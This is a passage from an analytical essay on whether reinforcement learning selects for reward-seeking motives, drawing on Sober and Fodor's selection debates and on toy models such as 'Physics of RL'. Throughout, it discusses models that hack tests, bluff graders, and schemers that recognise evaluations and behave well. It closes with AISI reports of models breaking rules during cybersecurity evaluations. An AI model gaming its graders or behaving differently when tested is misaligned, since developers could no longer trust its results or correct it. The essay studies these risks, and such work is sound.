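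Suppose a test-passing policy has 10% of the weight in a mixture and always scores 1, while an honest policy has 90% and always scores 0.9. Under the replicator equation, the test-passer's share initially grows at a rate of 0.009 per unit of time. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the rate is about 0.0016, less than a fifth as fast. The test-passer gains in both cases, but how soon it takes over depends on the algorithm.

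### Where the comparison breaks down

When the dark form's share of a moth population grows, the pale form's share must shrink. Two patterns inside a network can both gain influence, because influence there doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. They can also share parts, which two moths normally can't. A model needs to recognise a faulty test whether it is going to report the test or exploit it, so training that strengthens this ability for one purpose may help the other.

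New variants also arise differently. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* emphasises that breeders have to wait for a helpful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each training example. Chance still matters in reinforcement learning, because the model has to try an action before reward can strengthen it. But once the model has written the exception for 1900, the algorithm calculates which way to change each weight to make that exception more likely.

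Training also involves no inheritance from parent to offspring. The same network persists, and later updates, even from unrelated tasks, can weaken a pattern that earlier updates strengthened. A partial exception arises when many copies of a model read from and write to a shared memory, because ideas can then spread between copies without any change to the weights. Mallen and Shlegeris use this kind of cultural selection to explain how Grok, xAI's chatbot, came to call itself "MechaHitler".

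Finally, developers choose the tasks and the rewards, so they are more like pigeon breeders than like nature. The essay on selective breeding cites dogs as an encouraging precedent, since people bred them to get along with people and few breeds attack without provocation. Developers also have a standard of merit set in advance, which Bethell found missing in nature, so the claim that training produced the model its developers wanted can be false. But the essay goes too far when it says that developers have complete control over what they reward, since whoever wrote the leap-year tests decided how every point was awarded and still rewarded a mistake.

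Developers select a second time when they test a finished model and decide whether to release it or train it again. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that this works against many unwanted motivations, because the behaviour that earns reward in training can get the model rejected afterwards. Once the graph includes this step, a simple reward-seeker is no longer maximally fit, since a good test would expose it. The step may favour the intended motivation, but it may also favour a schemer that recognises the test and behaves well. If developers keep retraining until their tests show no problems, they may just be teaching the model to do well on those tests.

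A language model can have a concept of what its developers want, and can describe its own training in detail. That makes it easier for developers to teach the model complicated values, and it also makes scheming possible. Dog breeding is different because a dog can't decide to behave well in order to be chosen, and its genes contain no concept of what breeders want.

### Reflection and path dependence

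The authors say their theory leaves out some important causes, including reflection, in which a model thinks about what it wants and changes its mind. Oliver Habryka, replying to the original post, expected reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems, and by May 2026 Mallen agreed that it might be the dominant one. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our distant ancestors, and Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they can reason coherently over long periods. At present they tend to become incoherent in very long contexts, and their errors accumulate.

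Redwood Research thinks the misbehaviour of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It also warns that such motives may not last through deployment. A single copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared notes. A graph of the original training run would not predict this. Mallen and Shlegeris add that if AI systems eventually do most of the work of building their successors, they may shape motives deliberately and in fine detail, which would make a theory based on rewarded behaviour much less useful.

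Path dependence is a problem even for today's training. Suppose a model tries a crude form of cheating early on, gets caught several times and stops. It may then never try a subtler form that would have gone unnoticed and earned more reward. Another copy that found the subtle form first might end up cheating all the time. The two copies had the same graph and the same rewards, so fitness can't explain why they differ. The authors find such path dependence "somewhat plausible" and concede that, if it is real, their theory won't help much in predicting motives.

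## Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

Two copies of a model can earn the same rewards and end up with different motives. Biologists have a related problem when two traits always occur together, because any process that spreads one also spreads the other. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober dealt with such cases by distinguishing selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it.

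### The toy and the heart

Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy that contains balls of three sizes. The largest balls are red, the middle ones yellow and the smallest green. Inside the toy are several disks whose holes get smaller from one disk to the next. If a child holds the toy upright and shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. There was selection of green balls, since they got through. But they got through because they were small, so there was selection for smallness and not for greenness. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom.

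There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having it causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully, a definition Sober (2010) repeats in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait do better on average, for whatever reason. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts leave more offspring than animals without them, there is selection of both pumping and thumping, but presumably selection for pumping alone. Biologists have long known of such cases, including what geneticists call hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it lies close to a helpful one on the same chromosome.

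Selection for a trait is also comparative. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, adds that the alternatives in the population must cause their bearers to do worse. If every ball in the toy were small, smallness would give no ball an advantage. A claim about selection for a trait is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternatives.

### The frog and the fly

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection provides no basis for Sober's distinction. In *Against Darwinism*, he considers a frog that snaps at flies in a place where nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things therefore catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor asks which of the two behaviors the frog was selected for.

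Fodor's first target was some philosophers' attempt to explain what a thought is about by what evolution selected it for. On this view, a frog's snap is aimed at flies because natural selection selected it for catching flies. Fodor objected that "selected for" already has the feature that makes thoughts puzzling, which is that two descriptions of the same thing cannot always be swapped. Someone can believe that Venus is the morning star without believing that it is the evening star, though they are the same planet. Likewise, selection for catching flies does not imply selection for catching small dark things, even where all the small dark things are flies.

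To separate the two we have to ask what would happen if they came apart, for instance if most of the small dark things were airgun pellets. Fodor's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If there is selection for one trait but not for another that always accompanies it, then some statement about what would happen if they came apart must be true.
2. Only the intentions of an agent, or a law about which traits win, could make such a statement true.
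3. Natural selection has no intentions.
4. There are no laws about which traits win.
5. So there is never selection for just one of two traits that always occur together.

Fodor illustrated the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. Suppose the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. She is still selecting for price, because that is what she intends, and she would switch to short-rooted plants if buyers began to prefer them. Natural selection, unlike the grandmother, has no intentions. Fodor also argued that the value of a trait depends too heavily on the surroundings for there to be laws of selection. Being green may help an animal hide, but only against a green background, and even then it may hide the animal from potential mates.

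Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) and answered their many critics in the paperback edition.

### Causes and counterfactuals

Sober replied that causes can determine which trait is selected for, a role Fodor had assigned to intentions or laws. A ball falls or stays because of its size and the size of the holes, and nobody has to intend this. Fodor had discussed a version of the toy and conceded that its structure determines which trait it sorts for. Sober argued that if a toy's structure can determine this, so can whatever does the selecting in nature. For the peppered moth, that would be the eyesight of birds and the soot on the trees.

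Sober also thinks there are laws of the kind Fodor denied, although biologists call them models. Fisher's model of the sex ratio implies that if males outnumber females in a population of a certain kind, there will be selection for producing daughters. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas a law of fitness would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. That is a good reason to doubt that there is a single law of fitness. But Fisher's model isn't meant to be one, and it does predict what would happen if the sex ratio were different.

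The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also appealed to causes. They argued that dark colour helped moths to survive, and that no further mechanism is needed to distinguish it from the traits that merely accompanied it. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complained that their critics had misread them. They accepted that one of two linked traits may cause success, and that scientists can find out which. Someone who wonders whether the whisky or the ice makes them tipsy can try each without the other. Their point in *What Darwin Got Wrong* was that natural selection can't run this experiment and "can't look inside" the organism. It responds only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits.

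This seems to confuse what a process does with what an observer needs in order to understand it. The holes in the toy block the red balls whether or not anyone knows why. People need experiments to learn which trait matters, and biologists run them, for example by disabling one of two linked genes and then the other.

A better objection is that if "selected for" just means "causes success", then saying a trait was selected for because it causes success explains nothing. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini compare this to defending the law of effect by making it true by definition. They are right that such a statement explains nothing, but biologists mainly want to explain why a trait became common, not why it was selected for. The claim "hearts became common because they pump blood" could be false, since hearts might have spread by luck or because of some other effect.

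The frog is still a harder case than the heart. The heart's pumping and thumping are different effects, and an experimenter could in principle suppress one without the other. But the frog may have only one reflex, which we can describe in two ways. In his 2010 Philosophy Now review, *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini*, Massimo Pigliucci says that there was selection for catching flies and, as a by-product, selection of a tendency to catch anything that looks enough like one. That is reasonable as far as it goes, since a dark moving shape triggers the snap and the fly provides the food, so both are part of the causal explanation.

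It is less clear that this story settles what the frog is *trying* to catch. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, notes that philosophers commonly use Sober's distinction to settle such questions, and that Goode and Griffiths have seriously attacked the practice. For a trained model, this second problem matters more, because we may know exactly which outputs earned reward and still not know what the model was aiming at when it produced them.

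### Rival motives with the same outputs

Fodor noticed that reinforcement raises the same difficulty as natural selection. Desires with different contents can cause the same behaviour, so we can't tell them apart by their consequences for reinforcement. *What Darwin Got Wrong* therefore compares Darwin with Skinner. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects in *It Got Eaten* (London Review of Books) that the two theories are about different things, so one could be right and the other wrong. But machine training faces both forms of the problem, because it selects by reinforcing.

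A coding model that wants to help its user and one that wants to please the grader get the same score if they write the same code in training. A third model writes careless code and scores badly. The model that wants to please the grader outscores the careless one because of that desire. Training therefore selects for wanting to please the grader *as opposed to carelessness*, but not as opposed to wanting to help the user. People who say that training selects for reward-seeking often have evidence only for the comparison with carelessness.

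The same holds if a single model sometimes reasons about its user and sometimes about its grader before it writes the code. Policy-gradient training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer, even if the grader scores only the answer. But if both kinds of reasoning succeed equally often, the reward favours neither on average.

Someone might object that training isn't limited to outputs in the way natural selection supposedly is. Gradient descent calculates a separate change for every weight, so two motives that produce the same output and earn the same reward could still receive different updates if they depend on different weights.

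A small example shows that this is correct. A model chooses between writing a correct function and a careless one, and two motives push it towards the correct function. The wish to help the user has strength 0.2, and the wish to please the grader has strength 0.1. The logistic function turns their sum into the probability of writing the correct function, which starts at 57%. The grader rewards only correct functions.

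In the simplest network, each strength is a single weight. A small increase in either weight has the same effect on the output, so every update adds the same amount to both. In a network with layers, each strength might instead be the product of two weights, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. The effect of changing one weight then depends on the size of the other, so the stronger motive grows faster. If the two weights in each pair start out equal and the steps are small, the strengths stay in the ratio of 2 to 1. Let training continue in both networks until the strengths add up to 3:

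| | Before training | After training, one weight per motive | After training, two weights per motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the wish to help the user | 0.2 | 1.55 | 2 |
| Strength of the wish to please the grader | 0.1 | 1.45 | 1 |
| Chance of the correct function in training | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of siding with the user in a conflict | 52% | 52% | 73% |

The last row is a new situation where the user wants the correct function but the grader scores the careless one higher, so we subtract the second strength from the first. The two networks behave identically at the end of training but differ noticeably when the motives conflict.

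The objection is therefore right that motives with the same outputs can receive different updates. But the reward does not explain the difference, because it multiplies the changes to both motives by the same number. If the wish to please the grader had started at 0.2 and the wish to help at 0.1, the same rewards would have left the wish to please the grader stronger. The difference comes from the starting strengths and the structure of the network, both of which belong to the implicit prior. Training favoured the motive that started stronger, but it would be misleading to say that the reward selected for it.

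Gradient descent can still distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. If a model's thought about its grader has no effect on its output, changing the weights that carry only that thought doesn't change the output, so the update doesn't change those weights. Training can strengthen a useless thought only if it shares weights with a useful one, much as a useless gene can spread when it is linked to a useful one.

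In a sense, then, training does depend on the model's internals. The gradient measures how much more or less probable the output would have been if each weight had been slightly different. This is a counterfactual, and Fodor doubted that a mindless process could be sensitive to counterfactuals. But the gradient compares different weights on the same prompt. To distinguish helping the user from pleasing the grader, we need a different prompt, one on which the two disagree. No update calculates what the model would do there unless the developers include such a prompt in training. Otherwise they have to test the model afterwards, as researchers did with a game-playing agent when they moved the coin it appeared to be chasing.

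### Humans and reproductive success

Writers on AI safety often use humans to make Turner's point that evolution can select for fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. By Sober's definition, "select for fitness" is loosely worded, because selection is only for traits that *cause* reproductive success, and reproductive success does not cause itself. If a breeder keeps only the palest moths, we would say the breeder selects for paleness, not for fitness, although the pale moths then have the highest fitness. In humans, natural selection presumably selected for traits such as sexual desire, affection for children and jealousy, which most people still have. Similarly, training selects for whatever dispositions cause high reward, and wanting reward is only one candidate.

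Sperm donation provides better evidence than contraception that people don't pursue reproductive success. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would pay a great deal to become a donor, yet very few men are interested, even though many know that donating would spread their genes. The usual evidence is contraception, which lets people have sex without having children. But people limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, and foragers, for whom children are a burden, have tended to have fewer than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Evolution may have given people a set of desires that led to large families in some conditions and small ones in others, and still does.

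The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from such cases: that a model trained on some reward *need not* want that reward, and that it *cannot* want it. Humans support the first but refute the second, because at least a few people do aim to leave as many descendants as they can. Neither conclusion establishes how likely a trained model is to want reward. Byrnes declines to estimate that probability without knowing the details of the learning algorithm, and he considers evolution too unlike AI training to base an estimate on.

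The comparison with humans calls for caution because a creature can't want something it has no concept of. The concept of inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an animal's behaviour on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, dates from 1964. No early human could have aimed at it, so natural selection could not favour that aim. People could want many children, and many did. A language model, by contrast, has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. On this point the human example probably understates the chance of reward-seeking, though we can't tell from it by how much.

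Some people draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that we should judge it by the species rather than the individual, and there are now more than eight billion humans. They add that an ancient Sumerian who lived for children and kin was pursuing something very close to genetic success. This may be a fair way to judge whether evolution produced the *result* it selected for. But a helpful model and a reward-seeking model can produce the same result in training, so we can't infer either model's goal from that result. And someone whose aim is only close to reproductive success may not keep achieving it when circumstances change.

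### Meanings of "selects for reward-seeking"

The weakest meaning is selection *of* reward-seekers, in which models that seek reward score above average and become more influential. This could happen even if the motive did not raise their scores. More capable models, for example, might both write better code and think more about their graders. Training might also tend to end in reward-seeking because the network started out close to it. That would be a fact about the implicit prior, and it could matter a great deal, but it would not mean that the reward selected for the motive.

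Selection *for* reward-seeking requires that acting on beliefs about the grader causes a model to score higher than some specified rival. This could happen with the faulty leap-year test if half of the training tasks used only the ten tests, the other half added a reward model that deducted two points for a suspicious exception, and the prompt revealed which grader was in use.

| Motivation | Score with tests only | Score with the reward model added | Average |
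|---|---|---|---|
| To write what the user needs | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| To pass the tests | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| To get reward | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Reward-seeking only ties with one of its rivals when either grader is used alone, but it beats both rivals when both graders are used, because it changes its behaviour to suit the grader. A schemer would also average 9.5, so the training selects for acting on beliefs about the grader, whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to power. A model with a separate habit for each grader could do equally well until the developers introduced a third.

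The developers can test this explanation by hiding which grader is in use, as an experimenter might muffle a heart to see whether its noise matters. A reward-seeker must then either always add the exception or never add it, and it averages 9 either way, the same as its rivals. If reward-seeking models still do better, their beliefs about the grader can't be the reason, and there would be selection of reward-seekers without selection for reward-seeking.

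## Which dispositions training can reach

Training may never produce a reward-seeker, even one that would outscore every rival, because comparing the fitness of dispositions doesn't show which ones training can reach. This objection came up in a forum debate about shard theory, which treats an agent's values as many small drives, each formed by past rewards and active only in certain situations. A defender of the theory imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves will eventually develop sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would be far fitter than wolves without them. The gunsmith is right about the fitness advantage, but no series of mutations could give wolves rifles.

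The same commenter gave a machine-learning example using AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft. Suppose the game had a glitch that gave a reward of a million points for 300 precise actions in a row. If AlphaStar had an even chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts. Training updates the program's weights using only rewards it has obtained, so the million points would never affect them.

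### How rarity delays selection

In less extreme cases, the two-action update depends on how often the model already takes the rewarded action. If action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns nothing, the expected change in θ is 0.25η when A's probability p is 0.5. When p is 0.001, the expected change is only about 0.001η, roughly 250 times smaller.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the same factor, p(1 − p), for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Only groups that contain both actions change the odds between them. With groups of eight, the two starting points compare like this:

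| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group contains both actions | 99% | 0.8% |
| Chance that 1,000 attempts never include A | practically zero | 37% |
| Average-sized updates needed to reach p = 0.9, with η = 0.1 | about 130 | about 10,300 |

A rare action can still become dominant if training lasts long enough, but the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the action's rarity. Training may last long enough for an action taken one time in a thousand, but not for the StarCraft glitch.

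Selection is unlikely to produce a complex trait whose partial forms are useless, but a model may be able to reach a rare behaviour through intermediate steps that each earn reward. A coding model might first skip an awkward test, then edit one, then start reasoning about what the grader checks. Each success makes the next step more likely. A model that reasons about its grader may also search for ways to score well, and so try things it would rarely find by chance.

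Reward-seeking doesn't start at zero in language models either. *Physics of RL* points to reward-seeking reasoning that has already emerged in practice. If a model reasons about its grader in some attempts and not in others, training can act on that difference, whatever its cause. The wolf example therefore shows that a disposition won't necessarily appear just because it would be fit, but it is a poor model for a disposition that developers have already seen. The important factors in that case are how common the disposition is before training and how much it helps.

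### The arguments that fill the gap

Reward also doesn't rule out some very strange motives. Training on human approval favours a model that wants approval, but it equally favours one that wants approval until next year and cheese after that. Most people would reasonably dismiss the second motive as needlessly complicated. But as the person who came up with the gunsmith example pointed out, that is a claim about how networks learn, not about which behaviour earns reward. It is a claim about the implicit prior, which people usually argue about in terms of pretraining, simplicity, speed or counting.

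Pretraining determines what a model is likely to try first, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever succeeds. Developers can influence this starting point. Geodesic Research, a group that studies how to prepare models for reinforcement learning, says that it has built a tendency towards good behaviour into base models and that leading companies now use such techniques. In a related experiment, Edward James Young of Geodesic and other researchers trained a large model, Nemotron 120B, on synthetic documents that described AIs as misbehaving in a special mode, marked by a new token, and behaving well otherwise. This let the researchers control where the misbehaviour spread.

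According to **simplicity** arguments, networks more readily learn dispositions that take less information to specify. If each extra yes-or-no detail halves the share of weight settings that implement a disposition, ten extra details would make it about a thousand times rarer. "Do whatever scores well" seems simple because it needs no separate clause for each task, but how much information a disposition takes depends on the concepts a network already has. After pretraining, "what the user wants" may take no more information to specify than "what the grader wants". There is also no agreed way to measure how much information a motive takes inside a network.

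Speed arguments favour dispositions that need less computation. A model with a habit of passing tests can act at once, while a reward-seeker has to work out what the grader will reward, and a schemer also has to consider its longer plan. Speed therefore counts against reward-seekers and schemers, unless they store their conclusions as habits. If developers deduct points for long reasoning, however, the deduction is part of the reward and belongs in the fitness calculation, not in the prior.

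Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses a counting argument, which starts from the number of possible motives. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to score well in training, while comparatively few motives match what the developers intended, so training seems more likely to produce one of those goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that this style of argument would also support false conclusions. If ten of twenty yes-or-no questions are used in training, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other ten. All of them are consistent with perfect answers in training, but only one is entirely right. If every way were equally likely, a trained network would do no better than chance on new questions, but real networks usually do much better.

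Defenders reply that we should count settings of the weights, since far more settings may implement a simple rule than an arbitrary list of answers. This answers the objection but turns the argument into one about simplicity, and nobody can yet count the settings of a large model that produce a particular motive. The result also depends on how an analyst divides up the possible motives. A thousand long-term goals, each 1/32 as likely as reward-seeking, would together be about 31 times as likely as reward-seeking. But the analyst could just as well split reward-seeking into a thousand versions with different target scores and time periods.

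These arguments give reasons to take a motive seriously, but they often conflict. Simplicity counts against the cheese motive, while the counting argument may favor scheming and the speed argument may count against it. None of them includes an estimate of how much reward it takes to overcome the others.

### When the prior becomes an excuse

Someone can say that reward-seeking was fit if a model turns out to be a reward-seeker, or that habits had a strong prior if it turns out to be a bundle of habits.

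Researchers can measure the prior before training, or set it themselves. To measure it, they can sample the starting model many times and record how often each behaviour occurs and how well it scores. They can also reward two motives equally, see which one the model develops, and use the result to predict the outcome of a different training run. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied simpler agents, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and testing the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that conspicuous features of the tasks strongly influenced which goals carried over, and experimenters can vary a prior of this kind.

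Bottman and Oblomkov show how a measurement taken before training can predict the result of training. They asked language models whether a Python function was correct. Answering CORRECT earned a reward b without any check, even if the function had a bug. Answering BUGGY earned a reward r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. On a buggy function, bluffing with CORRECT therefore always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only with probability p, the share of the model's proposed inputs that make the function fail.

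Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule that honest attempts should win if pr/b > 1. They tested it on two coding models, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". For one of the coding models, p was 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so honest attempts should win if r is more than about 1.36 times b. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model nearly always taking the safe payment.

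Some runs slightly below the threshold also recovered, because practice raised p before bluffs replaced the honest attempts. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. Better answers no longer earned more reward, and every lottery run below the threshold ended in bluffing.

For one set of logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.92, they recorded their predictions before the runs finished. They predicted that each of three ordinary runs had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and that all three lottery runs would collapse and stay below the ordinary ones. No ordinary run recovered. The ordinary runs ended between 20% and 47% honest, and the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

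The researchers recorded the starting success rate beforehand, so it can't be invoked later to explain away the result. But the experiment concerns what a model says, not why it says it. To apply the method to reward-seeking, researchers would have to measure how often a model reasons about reward and how much that reasoning helps.

### The "Physics of RL" model

Those two quantities are the starting point of *Physics of RL*, a mathematical model published in March 2026. It considers a set of training environments, each a type of task with its own grader. In each environment it divides the model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

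R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of the others. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because it imagines the alternative to reward-seeking as a set of habits that suit one environment. The difference s − l is the skill gap.

Each of p, s and l depends on its own underlying parameter through the logistic function, as p did in the two-action case. If training follows the gradient of R, the parameters change at these rates:

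- for p: a · p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for s: b · p · s(1 − s)
- for l: c · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The constants a, b and c are learnabilities, which measure how quickly each quantity responds to training. The first line is the two-action formula again, with the skill gap in place of the gap in rewards. The other two lines add the effect of practice, so the model improves faster at approaches it uses more often. A rare way of thinking is therefore at a double disadvantage, because training seldom reinforces it and the model seldom practises it.

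Suppose all three learnabilities are 1 and the model reasons about reward in a fraction p = 1% of its attempts, earning 0.7 on average when it does and 0.3 when it relies on its local habits. The parameter for local skill then grows about 50 times as fast as the parameter for p. By the time the habits also earn 0.7, p has risen only to about 1.01%. After that the habits earn more, and reward-seeking declines. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if the skill gap is large and the habits improve slowly, or if the model gets better at reward-seeking so fast that it overtakes the habits.

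More environments change the result if learning transfers between them. Suppose that when training makes the model more likely to think about reward in one environment, that likelihood rises equally in all the others, while neither skill transfers. With N environments, the push towards reward-seeking is then N times as strong, and the habits improve no faster than before. With the other numbers unchanged, 50 environments raise reward-seeking to less than 4% before the habits catch up, but with 100 it becomes dominant. The tipping point is about 70 environments, or about 700 if the model starts by reasoning about reward in only 0.1% of attempts.

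The post's main prediction is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability. The number of environments needed forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales. The same pattern appears in the post's simulations when environments differ in difficulty and transfer is weaker between dissimilar tasks.

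The prediction rests on a number of assumptions:

- every attempt either is reward-seeking or is not, with nothing in between;
- both approaches can eventually earn the full reward;
- getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other;
- the effects of different environments simply add up;
- training covers all the environments at the same time;
- reasoning about reward helps on average, and it transfers at least as well as the local skills do.

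The post calls several of these assumptions unrealistic, and not all of them favour the prediction. For example, if local skills also helped reward-seekers, reward-seeking would spread more easily. The post expects much the same result if training moved through increasingly difficult environments.

A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that its model leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. If a reward-seeker needs the local skill anyway to write good code, it may do better to improve that skill than to think about the grader. But a single general skill may be easier to learn than hundreds of local ones, which could favor reward-seeking instead.

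A more serious problem is that the model includes only one general disposition. Another commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely, and arithmetic isn't reward-seeking. The wish to help the user applies to as many tasks as the wish for reward does. Diversity may therefore favour general motives over local habits without favouring reward-seeking over helpfulness. Training would favour reward-seeking over helpfulness only if reasoning about the grader earns more reward than reasoning about the user, which can happen when graders make mistakes.

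### The proposed experiments and the ones that exist

*Physics of RL* argues that analysing existing training runs would be hopeless, because researchers couldn't isolate any single assumption. It proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would choose or build environments in which reasoning about reward gives a measured advantage. They would then fine-tune a model to reason that way more often, a step the post calls prior-boosting, so that short training runs could reinforce the habit.

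Next, they would train on each environment alone. Reward-seeking should spread along an S-shaped curve, faster where the skill gap is larger. Tests on the other environments would show how far the reasoning and the skills transfer. Finally, they would train on several environments at once and check whether reward-seeking now takes over from a lower starting probability.

No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction about diversity directly, but there is evidence on parts of the model. The Alice and Bob experiment resembles prior-boosting, since Barzdukas and colleagues planted two characters before reinforcement learning and observed which one training reinforced. In one variant, the two policies were distinguished by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, rather than by the names they gave. Rewarding correct answers again selected the policy that answered correctly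 in training. So a reward that depends only on answers can change how a model reasons, at least if each style of reasoning comes with different answers. The experiment did not plant reasoning about reward or vary the number of environments to find a tipping point.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured something close to transfer. In their code task, CORRECT is the right answer on programs without bugs, so training on those programs also encourages bluffing on programs with bugs. They compared gradients before reinforcement learning to estimate how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the other. The estimates implied that if pr/b rose above about 2.2, the reward for finding bugs would start to worsen the model's judgement of correct programs. At a ratio of 2, both coding models still recognised correct programs about as often as before, but at 3 they called only 45% and 52% of them correct.

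*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that, in small agents, more varied layouts and objects in the first stage of training closed the gap between performance on familiar and new tasks. This supports the idea that diversity produces general abilities. But the agents with the most varied early training learned the least over a longer sequence of task sets. *Physics of RL* leaves out this effect because it trains on everything at once.

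*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* gives a reason to doubt the prediction itself. When developers alternate between training objectives, the result may depend on how easily the model can tell the environments apart. The model might become a generalist, but it might also learn a separate policy for each environment or keep switching between strategies. On this view, training on many environments could produce one general motive if they look alike, but a separate habit for each if they are clearly labelled.

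Evidence from large models is more limited. Højmark and colleagues found stronger signs of reward-seeking late in one OpenAI training run than early on, but a comparison within one run can't separate the effects of diversity and longer training.

### A toy model of starting points

A second mathematical model from 2026, by two researchers at Geodesic, focuses on what an AI model is likely to do when reinforcement learning begins. The mathematical model has one task and a few possible actions. As in the mixture formula behind the Alice and Bob experiment, the push on each action is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two actions earn the same reward, the more common one therefore increases its lead as long as some attempts still fail. For example, if the two actions start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, each earns a reward of 1, and failure earns 0,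 the initial pushes are 0.054 and 0.036.

Geodesic also considers a model that can either attempt a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. At first, 8% of its attempts are faithful, 2% are hacks and 90% are failures. Training gives the faithful approach a push of 0.057 and the hack only 0.018, although the hack earns more. Later, when the failures have disappeared and 98% of attempts are faithful, the average reward is 0.804. The faithful approach earns 0.8, slightly below average, so its push is now −0.004 while the hack's is +0.004, and training begins to favour hacking. In this model, a good starting point delays hacking, but if training continues for long enough, the model always ends up hacking.

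Chance also affects which dispositions training reaches. When Geodesic simulated training with random samples instead of averages, runs that began with two equally good actions at equal probabilities often ended with very unequal ones, because an action that happened to be sampled early gained a lead. Small batches and large steps widened the gap.

The last version replaces actions with motives. An aligned and a misaligned motive lead to success equally often in training but to different behavior in a new situation. Three simulated runs started with different mixtures of the two motives and had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive produced good behavior in the new situation.

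The two models differ in how much the starting point matters. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking has an advantage, and enough diversity can overcome a low starting probability. In Geodesic's model, two motives that earn equal reward keep their initial order on average, however long training continues. If reward-seeking and helpfulness both score perfectly because the graders are accurate, Geodesic's model should describe their competition better. But if the graders make mistakes that a reward-seeker can predict, reward-seeking can again earn more reward than helpfulness.

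Geodesic warns that its simulations don't prove that language models behave this way, and lists training on multiple tasks as future work. But experiments could refute both models in ways they couldn't refute the bare claim that "training selects for reward-seeking". In the single environment where reward-seeking earns 0.7, habits earn 0.3 and the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, *Physics of RL* predicts that reward-seeking will stay rare if all three learnabilities are equal. Finding it in 60% of attempts after training would show that the paper's model is wrong. Someone who had said only that training selects for reward-seeking could accept either result, attributing it to the reward if reward-seeking spread and to the prior if it didn't.

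The models could lose this advantage if people chose the learnabilities and the strength of transfer after seeing the results. A fair test would estimate both on a few environments and then predict the results on many. Researchers could train copies of one model on 1, 10 and 100 environments, keeping the average skill gap and the starting rate of reasoning about reward the same. They could then train more copies on the same tasks, with labels that make the environments easy to tell apart. *Physics of RL* predicts that reward-seeking will spread as the number of environments grows. If the labelled copies learn separate habits instead, the number of environments matters less than whether the model can distinguish them.

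## What reward hacking shows about motivation

People who believe that training selects for reward-seeking often cite models that cheat on their tests. Researchers can count how often models cheat, but they can't tell from that count how many models seek reward, because several motives could lead a model to cheat.

### How often models hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about what the model may attack and how. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a second AI model read the record of each run and marked any action that broke the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all of them sometimes tried to. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article, reports rates of 8% to 14% of runs across five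 models. The true rates may be higher, because the second model could miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability.

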